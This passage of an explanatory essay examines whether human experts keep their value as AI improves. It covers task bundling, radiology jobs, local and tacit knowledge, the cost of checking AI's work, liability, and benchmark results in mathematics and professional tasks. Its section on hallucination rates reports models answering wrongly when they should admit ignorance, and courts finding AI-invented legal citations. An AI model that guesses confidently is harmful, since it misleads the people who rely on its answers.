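In this example, the bundle is weak if catching up takes less than an hour and a half, and the firm should give the drafting to AI. If it takes longer, the bundle is strong, and the firm does better by letting the lawyer do both tasks with AI's help.

In a weak bundle, the lawyer stops drafting, but lawyers as a group lose work only if demand is inelastic enough. A firm with 1,600 cases a week needs 200 lawyers without AI and 100 after splitting the job, so its caseload would have to double to keep them all employed. In a strong bundle, AI improves the lawyer's work without replacing the lawyer. Garicano and colleagues find that this protects both jobs and workers' share of the revenue. The protection is partial, since the same firm would need only 140 lawyers if it used AI as an assistant and its caseload stayed the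 same.

Markus' Academy summarises a talk in which Garicano explained what holds bundles of tasks together (*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). One person may need to do several things at once, as a surgeon does when an operation goes wrong. Knowledge from one task may help with another, as when something a doctor notices in conversation changes how they read a test result. An employer who sees only the final outcome may also prefer to hold one person responsible for all of it.

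Even a weak bundle stays whole until AI crosses what Garicano calls the autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which it can do a task without a person. Cruise control is below the threshold and a self-driving car is above it. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy writes that AI is already crossing it for workers such as writers, but mostly has not for workers such as nurses, store managers and factory managers. Garicano expects most careers to stay in this middle group, with only a few per cent of jobs consisting of clean, easily checked tasks. He concedes that little good research exists on which bundles will survive, so these shares are guesses.

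### When a team of specialists can beat AI

Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, who work at Google DeepMind, apply the same idea to teams in *Organizing Intelligence*. Their example has six coders, who have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers, who have the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, a kind of average that gives most weight to the weaker one:

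competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each has an average skill of 5 at both tasks, so it scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would outscore each person working alone but not the team. The paper calls the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence". When writers join the coders, a coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13, although no coder has become better at coding.

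People also differ in how well they coordinate, and in this model, as in Becker and Murphy's, coordination limits how large a firm should grow. If *c* is the firm's average coordination skill, its best size is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination skill of 0.75, so their best firm has six people. The example also includes two coordinators, who are bad at both tasks but have a coordination skill of 0.97. Adding a coordinator to a team raises its best size to seven. A coordinator earns 2.41 in a team but would earn 0.70 alone.

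Firms can then run any number of copies of an AI for 1 unit of compute each. People who stay out of these firms can earn 0.25 elsewhere. The paper tracks how people's jobs and pay change as the AI improves.

| What the AI can do | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | All employed, paid 4.15 | All employed, paid 2.41 |
| Matches the average person working alone | All employed, paid 2.90 | All employed, paid 1.30 |
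| Beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before | All employed, paid 0.39 | All employed, paid 0.48 |
| Has modest task skills but coordinates well enough for firms to grow without limit | All employed, in a small market | Some unemployed |
| Beats everyone at both tasks and at coordinating | All employed, in a small market | All unemployed |

The specialists keep their jobs in every row, but by the third row their pay has fallen by nine-tenths. In the last row they keep their jobs because of comparative advantage, a result the paper limits to AI that has only just passed human level.

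The human advantage ends sooner if people can earn more elsewhere. If that outside pay rises to 1 in the paper's model, the same as the price of an AI copy, all the specialists can lose their jobs to an AI that is worse than their team at the actual work. With an AI skill of 4 at both tasks, all twelve specialists keep working until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose their jobs. The best AI firm then has about 11 copies, each producing about as much as a person in a human team of six. The loss can also be gradual. If the AI's coordination is 0.96, specialists and AI work in the same firms, and the number of specialists falls steadily to zero as the AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.3.

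A more general version of the model has one type of worker and many tasks. People disappear from the industry when

s + (c_H − c_AI) × ln(1 + m) ≤ w/r

Here *s* is people's productivity relative to AI at the task where they compare best, c_H and c_AI are the coordination skills of people and AI, and *m* is the best size of an AI-only firm. The last term compares *w*, what people could earn elsewhere, with *r*, the cost of an AI copy. In the paper's example, people are half as productive as AI at every task, have a coordination skill of 0.95, and could earn elsewhere 0.6 times the cost of an AI copy. They lose their place in the firm when AI's coordination skill reaches about 0.88, still below their own.

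Current AI agents seem to coordinate poorly. The paper cites estimates that doubling a team of agents raises its output by only about 40 to 60 per cent, though this ignores the value of finishing sooner. The bigger weakness in the argument is its assumption that there is only one kind of AI, whose copies all have the same strengths. If a firm could rent one model with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, it could get the same mix of skills from machines for the price of compute.

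### Radiology

Radiology is the best-known test of these ideas. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years after Hinton's remark, the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Gans notes that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (CNN) cites official projections that employment in radiology will grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with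 3 per cent for all occupations.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, which is a smaller part of the job than he implied. In the interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano told Yascha Mounk that radiologists spend only 30 per cent of their time looking at scans. If this figure is right and AI did all the reading, each radiologist could handle about 43 per cent more cases, and the number of cases would have to grow by that much to keep all radiologists employed. It grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

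Individual jobs differ widely from the average. Jeff Chang, who worked as an emergency radiologist before co-founding a company that sells AI to the profession, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, or one every three to four minutes if the shift lasted ten hours. A job like that consists almost entirely of reading, so it is a much weaker bundle than the job of a radiologist who spends the day with surgeons and patients.

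Radiology supports the theory's simplest claim, that AI can be good at a job's best-known task without ending the job. But it is weak evidence for the focus mechanism, because AI has not yet taken over reading scans in the United States. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Chang's software drafts the conclusions of reports and saves a radiologist nearly an hour per shift. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), compares AI in health care to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars did.

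Growing demand explains the jobs and pay more simply. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster, which has led to more scans. The number of scans has grown faster than the number of people who can read them, so pay would probably have risen even if the tasks in a radiologist's job did not depend on one another.

Delay therefore explains part of the record, and the delay is getting shorter. Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that in June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave priority status to two systems that interpret chest X-rays and draft the whole report. A radiologist would still check the drafts, for a medical reason as well as a legal one. AI makes some mistakes that people would not, as Knowable Magazine explains in *AI won’t replace radiologists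 but will change their jobs*.

European regulators have gone further. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won the first European approval for AI that closes breast screening cases without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. European programmes have every mammogram read twice, and about 97 per cent are normal. The approval lets AI report the clearly normal ones by itself, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. If AI cleared half of 100,000 mammograms, radiologists would do between 50,000 and 100,000 readings instead of 200,000.

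Screening is likely to be the first part of radiology that AI takes over. A clearly normal mammogram needs no discussion with a surgeon and no decision about treatment, so reading one depends little on the rest of the job. Europe is short of radiologists and is screening more age groups, so AI will probably reduce radiologists' workload before it replaces any of them. If their pay holds up once they no longer read most mammograms, that will be much better evidence for the theory than anything since 2016.

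### How a bundle can stop protecting experts

Protecting a senior job can eliminate a junior one. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models jobs whose pay depends on their most expert task. Giving easy tasks to a senior expert wastes expensive time, but if someone else does them, each person has to reconstruct what the other did. Firms weigh the wasted time against the reconstruction when they decide which tasks belong in each job.

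Suppose a partner in a law firm advises clients, an associate drafts documents, and AI learns to draft. If clients or regulators insist that a partner run the AI and take responsibility for its drafts, the partner's job survives and gets broader, but the associate's disappears. Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can have this effect. Today's experts then keep their position, but the profession loses the job in which their successors would have learned the work.

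Firms can also redesign how tasks connect. Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has a standardised interface, because then the person who uses its output doesn't need to know how it was produced. In the earlier example, AI that wrote the lawyer a good summary of each case might cut the catching-up time from two hours to half an hour. The strong bundle would then become a weak one, even if AI had not improved at drafting. Garicano considers this kind of unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation itself. If coordination becomes easy enough, he expects only "shells" of jobs to remain, which many more people could do, so the extra pay for expertise would collapse. But Gans also finds that reducing the loss of context can lead firms to put split jobs back together.

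The work left after automation may not suit the same experts. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI has begun to read images. The hospital might ask each radiologist to consult with physicians and supervise the AI, or it might give the consulting to a senior clinician and the supervision to a technical specialist. Either way, radiologists might no longer earn anything for reading scans, the skill that used to justify their pay.

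AI may eventually learn the last task too. Multiplying the reliability of each step raises the expert's pay, but it also raises the reward for replacing the expert. In the consulting example, suppose AI learns to get the fifth step right 95 per cent of the time, while the expert gets it right 90 per cent of the time. Giving that step to AI would add about $20 to the value of a report if the other four steps were each 80 per cent reliable, but $48 if AI already did each of them with 99 per cent reliability. The firm would also save the expert's fee, which by then might be high. High pay created a similar incentive to replace Britain's handloom weavers.

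A reader who commented on Imas's article concluded from this that firms might ignore a job with 20 tasks until tools developed elsewhere could do 19 of them, then automate the last one and eliminate the job overnight. Experts would become more and more valuable, then lose all their value. Wages follow a similar path in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict even before the job is eliminated, because experts contribute more while the firm gains a credible alternative to them.

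Full automation may be slow to arrive, however. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that making AI more accurate gets disproportionately expensive as it approaches the level needed to work alone. For many tasks, the cheapest arrangement would then be for AI to do part of the work and a person to finish it. This could last, but how long depends on the price of compute, since automation that costs too much today may be affordable a few years later.

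## The case that experts know things AI cannot get or be trusted with

Experts could also keep their value by having something that AI systems lack, regardless of how the tasks in their jobs fit together. Some of their knowledge is scattered among thousands of people and places, and some they can't put into words. When AI does the work, someone has to notice its mistakes and take responsibility for them.

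### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about scattered knowledge in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was responding to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a well-informed planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could be well enough informed, because much of what it would need to know is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey or who has spare stock during a shortage. He concluded that decisions should rest with the people on the spot.

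In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI changes this conclusion. They model a company with a head office and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Head office can make each manager's efforts more valuable by coordinating the cafés. But managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they could carry on alone if they fell out with the chain. If nobody can transfer a manager's knowledge, a café is worth nothing to head office without its manager. Head office then gains nothing by owning the cafés, so the managers should own them, as Hayek would have expected.

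AI can turn a manager's knowledge into data that head office can copy, and it lets head office process more data at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that head office can track. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without head office. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. Then λ has to be about 2.5 if head office can track only five cafés, but 1.24 is enough if AI lets it track all ten.

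The same logic affects what local experts earn. Suppose a café makes 100 when its manager and head office cooperate, and they share equally whatever they gain by cooperating:

| Situation | Manager could make alone | Head office could make alone | Manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager has the café and the knowledge | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Head office has the café, manager has the knowledge | 0 | 0 | 50 |
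| Head office has the café, and AI has the knowledge | 0 | 90 | 5 |

The manager knows as much in the last row as in the first, but the knowledge no longer gives them any bargaining power.

Retailers centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when shops mixed dough, which biscuits they baked and when they handed out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Information technology was probably only one cause, and shops are an easy case because tills record every sale. Nothing similar records what a family doctor notices about a patient over twenty years. When Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San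 Francisco office, the shop made no profit and the model made some comically bad choices.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favour local decisions. Head office may lack data on rare situations, and people on the spot can read a face or feel a fault. Circumstances may change too fast for a distant decision-maker, and signals can be slow. A signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to operate without waiting for instructions. Delay is a reason to make decisions close to the work, but the rover is itself a machine, and a local AI system can make those decisions as well as a local expert can.

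### Know-how that nobody can write down

A café manager's knowledge of local tastes could go into a database if someone recorded it, but experts can't record their tacit knowledge in the same way. Autor called this "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper and used it to explain why computers had taken over so much clerical work but so little of what managers and cleaners do. He also described how a machine could get round it by learning from examples of good work and inferring the rules that people follow without knowing them.

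Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list evidence that this is working. AI matches or beats people at many tests of vision and language, self-driving cars learn from records of earlier journeys, and workplace software picks up experts' habits from transcripts and eye movements. AI also finds patterns that no person could list, such as those in protein structures.

Learning from examples requires some way to tell good examples from bad ones. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) therefore divide work into what people can and cannot measure, and expect AI to take over anything measurable, however prestigious. Acemoglu uses a similar distinction to argue that AI's effects will be modest. He estimated that it would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and by less than 0.53 per cent after allowing for tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective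 measure of success. The estimate predates today's AI agents, but the distinction still matters for work such as psychotherapy, where practitioners disagree about what counts as success.

Experts can help AI across this boundary by recording what they know. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of automating a task is

cost = complexity / (compute × (public knowledge + private data))

Adding one unit of private data halves the cost when there is one unit of public knowledge, but cuts it by only a tenth when there are nine. Experts who sell their know-how as training data therefore do better if they sell early. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals rationally create the data that trains their replacements. A tax adviser who refuses to take part gains little if others accept, because the AI learns the work anyway.

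This is a theoretical prediction, but professionals are already writing down their standards for AI developers. Companies such as Surge AI, Handshake AI and micro1 recruit them to produce tests and training material. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a measure of factual knowledge called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The tests that appear alongside it include 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria by physicians, and 70 research tasks that scientists wrote and reviewed. The legal AI company Harvey has a private set of 120 tasks from 24 areas of law. These tests suggest that developers want expertise, but they are weaker evidence that developers can obtain its tacit part, because a marking scheme contains only what a doctor can put into words. Recordings of doctors at work would capture more of that tacit knowledge.

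Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI is weaker on rare cases, for which there are few examples. A toddler may recognise elephants after seeing a couple of pictures, while AI systems typically need many. In medicine, mistakes in rare cases are often the most dangerous. People also still have an advantage in work that needs dexterity or sensitivity to others' moods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink to ever rarer cases, which might support a few specialists but not a whole profession.

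### Cheap work that is expensive to check

An AI system that knew everything an expert knows would still make mistakes, and its user would have to find them. Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that AI has reduced the effort of producing knowledge but not of understanding or verifying it, so defining problems and checking answers remain largely human work. The economist John List adds that it takes an expert to detect the errors in nearly correct work. Anyone can see that a contract is missing a page, but most people who could not have drafted the contract would not notice if an otherwise perfect one named the wrong court.

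Catalini and colleagues build a model of the economy around this problem. People divide their time between measurable work, which AI agents can also do, and steering and checking, which they can't. Agents' work counts only if people can afford to verify it. In simplified form, the economy's effective labour is

checking^(1 − a) × (people's measurable work + s × agents' work)^a

where s is the share of agents' work that people can afford to verify, and a is the weight of measurable work. Suppose a is 0.5, and people supply 4 units of checking and 4 of measurable work, which gives 4 units of effective labour. Agents then do 100 units of work, of which people can verify 12. Effective labour rises to 8. An extra unit of checking now adds 1 unit instead of 0.5, while an extra unit of measurable work by a person adds 0.25 instead of 0.5. The expert's time becomes more valuable if they check work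 and less valuable if they do the kind of work that agents do.

The model also explains why firms may not pay for the checking. The cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for a mistake to show, divided by the expert's experience. A programming error may show in milliseconds and a bad venture investment only after years, during which whoever approved it remains responsible. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee problems before they appear. But if experienced people become scarce, their wages may rise faster than the time they save:

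| Who checks | Hourly wage | Hours until a mistake shows | Experience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $50 | 2 | 1 | $100 |
| Expert | $150 | 2 | 4 | $75 |
| Expert, once checkers are scarce | $250 | 2 | 4 | $125 |

If the firm will pay at most $100 for a check, it hires the expert at first and later can't afford to. It may still use the AI's work without a check, because AI does the task so cheaply. Catalini and colleagues call this combination the "runaway risk zone":

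| | People can afford to verify it | Verifying it costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They expect the gap between what agents can do and what people can check to widen, because more compute makes agents cheaper but doesn't give people more time. They also expect firms to have people set the goal, AI do the work, and people check the result. Staff who use AI in secret make checking harder, because their managers don't know which work needs extra scrutiny.

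Checking AI's work supports fewer experts as AI gets more reliable. A check is worth paying for if it costs less than the chance of a mistake multiplied by the chance that the checker finds it and by the loss the mistake would cause. If AI gets 1 per cent of contracts wrong, each mistake costs $5,000 and an expert finds nine in ten, a check is worth $45. If AI gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, a check is worth $4.50, and few experts would do it for that. If a mistake would cost $1 million, however, a check would still be worth $900. Expert checkers would therefore be left with the expensive matters, like the top American law firms that are losing their routine work.

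### How often models guess

Checking would be easier if AI systems indicated when they did not know something. The AA-Omniscience test includes questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. It calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

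Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the rate in November 2026 as 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate for the earlier GPT-6 Astra was 50 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so this weakness grew while OpenAI's models improved in other ways.

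A hallucination rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of right answers and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Together these imply the following rounded results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
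|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but about one in eight of its right-or-wrong answers is wrong, compared with one in 25 for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon fits better into a hierarchy like Garicano's, in which workers solve what they can and pass the rest to an expert, because it usually gives no answer when it lacks the right one. A firm that uses Fable gets more questions answered but has to check 91 answers to find the 12 wrong ones.

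Models are more reliable than they were a year earlier. When Artificial Analysis first released its test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. The current version is harder, because the company has removed questions that had become too easy. The test measures what models have memorised, so a model that can search the web should do better, as long as it searches for the right things.

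People sometimes skip even simple checks. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. Anyone with access to a legal database could have caught these errors in minutes, so the cases are better evidence of carelessness than of a shortage of expertise. They also show that courts hold lawyers responsible for what the AI wrote.

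### Letting machines do the checking

Machines can also take over verification, most clearly in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if few people understand why. Jarrahi asks who can assess work such as an AI system's counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Once someone has translated such an argument into Lean, a computer can check its logic.

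Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In Lean's standard library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, so a careless statement about fractions could be true for a reason nobody had in mind. Checking the statement takes expertise, but much less than checking a proof of several hundred pages.

Other fields have weaker checks:

| Work | How people or machines check it | What the check can miss |
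|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof assistant confirms every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Software | Automated tests | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Legal documents | Judges compare them with the sources and apply set criteria | Whether a court will accept the argument |
| Medical advice | Graders apply physicians' criteria | What happens to the patient |
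| Business strategy | Managers wait for results | What would have happened otherwise |

Law, medicine, management, teaching and most experimental science have no equivalent of Lean, because no set of formal rules settles whether an answer is right. Even in software, one of Artificial Analysis's coding tests measures whether a program's maintainers would accept an AI agent's change, which depends on judgement as well as correctness.

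AI can still help to check work in these fields without guaranteeing that it is correct. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, predicts that automated reviewers will find many flaws in research papers that human reviewers missed. It also predicts that experts who go through the flaws one by one will rarely dispute them, and that journals will accept fewer papers until researchers learn to run the same checks as they work.

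Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. If two AI reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one error in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. A human expert who misses three errors in ten is a worse reviewer than either, but could cut the errors that get through from ten in 100 to three if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An expert can therefore remain useful as a checker after AI has become better at checking. This advantage would shrink if AI models from different companies also made unrelated mistakes.

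Catalini and colleagues' definitions allow for automated verification. Once a check can be measured, such as whether a program passes a test, they count it as ordinary work that AI can do. Only unmeasured verification is then scarce, and its scarcity value depends on how quickly people find ways to measure it. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can review quickly, which would also let fewer experts supervise more agents.

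### Who answers for a mistake

Clients pay experts partly to have someone to hold responsible. Catalini and colleagues expect that as AI's work gets cheaper, firms will earn more by guaranteeing its results, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". But an insurer could cover losses without having an expert's knowledge. If AI makes a $1 million mistake in one case out of 10,000, an insurer could cover each case for $100 plus its own costs, which might be less than an expert would charge to look at it.

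The insurer needs a long record of AI's mistakes to set that price. Thousands of copies of the same model could also make the same mistake at once, a risk that is smaller with human professionals. Until insurers can deal with this, they may require an expert's check, as some require a surveyor's report before covering a building. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that governments have yet to write the rules on liability and insurance for AI.

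The law already reserves some work for people. Pilots, physicians and engineers need licences, and rules in finance, health, transport and criminal justice may continue to require human oversight. These rules can protect customers, because a patient can't judge a surgeon's skill before an operation and a licence excludes people without training. They can also protect incomes, by limiting how many surgeons compete for patients. Most licences probably do both, so when a profession opposes AI, it is hard to tell whether it is defending its customers or its income.

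One way to tell whether a rule protects customers or incomes is to ask what happens when the evidence changes. A rule that protects customers sets a standard for the result, and regulators relax it for any person or machine that meets the standard, as in the European approval of Vara's breast screening software. A rule that reserves a task for licence holders however well others do it protects incomes. American public insurers require a licensed physician to do the final reading of a scan, which may protect patients today. If AI alone came to miss fewer cancers than AI and a radiologist together, the requirement would mainly protect radiologists. Limits on what nurse practitioners may diagnose with AI's help would also become harder to justify if trials showed that their patients did as well as doctors' patients.

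A requirement that a person approve AI's work also protects customers only if the person has time to check it. A doctor who signs 100 AI-written reports an hour has 36 seconds for each, too little time to find a subtle mistake. The doctor would still be paid, but more for having a licence than for knowing medicine.

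## How well AI does expert work, and what experts add to it

A doctor who signs an AI-written report helps the patient only when they catch a mistake. Fields differ greatly in how often experts catch mistakes and how much AI can do without experts. AI has progressed furthest in mathematics and has the most trouble with work that takes a long time to judge or is judged by taste.

### Mathematics in 2026

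FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

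FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a high score does not prove that AI can discover anything new. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and making discoveries, and gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. AI solved one well before then. Most of the results below appear in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and the August result comes from Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

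| Month in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture |
| August | An unreleased Claude model raises the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2% |
| September | An internal OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids |
| October | OpenAI releases 706 significant results at once |
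| November | The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The Navier–Stokes result was only the second solution to a Millennium Prize problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was even more famous. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, which implies a very accurate estimate of how many prime numbers there are below a given size.

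Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written in that language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted it. The Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Mathematicians still have work to do on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They need to confirm that the formal theorem matches the real hypothesis, as Yates (2026) advises in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, and they want to know why the hypothesis is true. Five days after the announcement, there was no complete explanation that people could follow, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Hundreds of colleagues crowded into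 the lecture theatre when the mathematician Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say what new ideas it will yield. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have been close to a proof. Months earlier, he had shown colleagues an unfinished draft of about 900 pages.

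Hardly anyone expected AI to get this far so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Just before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Experts' beliefs about what AI can't do in their own field are therefore weak evidence, at least where a computer can check the answers.

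### Tests on professional work

A mathematical problem is fully stated, whereas a lawyer or an architect often starts with a folder of files and a vague request. OpenAI built a test called GDPval to get closer to ordinary professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned their own work into tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan (Patwardhan et al., 2025). Other professionals in the same occupation then compared AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

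In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 48 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for its GPT-5.2 that December and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best score is probably higher now. The test supplies the relevant files and clear instructions, but in a real job experts often have to work out for themselves what to do and which files they need.

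*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, produced a very different result at almost the same time. It used 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six.

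Part of the difference arises because many of the freelance projects needed video, sound or three-dimensional models. Length matters too. If a project had five parts, and AI did each one acceptably 48 per cent of the time, all five would be acceptable only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48^5). This is only an illustration, but it shows how AI could match experts on about half of single tasks and still fail at nearly every whole project.

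The Remote Labor Index score of 2.5 per cent can also rise quickly. Todd points out that AI's progress on tests is often steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Four doublings would take the score to 40 per cent. The October 2025 result is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026, but it still shows that a high score on single tasks does not imply an equally high score on whole projects.

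Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation that the testing company Vals AI ran on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which the leading model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks. Counting a task as passed only when every requirement is met can make a good model look bad. If a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 93 per cent of the time, it will meet all 20 in only 23 per cent of tasks, but will usually miss just one or two. At 99 per cent per requirement, it would pass 82 per cent of tasks.

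A lawyer can save a lot of time by correcting the 93 per cent version, but a client without a lawyer cannot tell where it is wrong. AI work of the same quality is therefore worth more to an expert than to a novice, until it is good enough that nobody needs to correct it.

### Work that is hard to check

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can run millions of attempts if a computer can mark the results, as it can for a proof or a program. This is harder when success is ill-defined or takes years to show. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

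METR's "time horizon" measures progress on the first kind of task. METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in a November 2026 update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

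The CRUX research project has found a similar contrast. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed help once, because it had forgotten where it had stored some login details.

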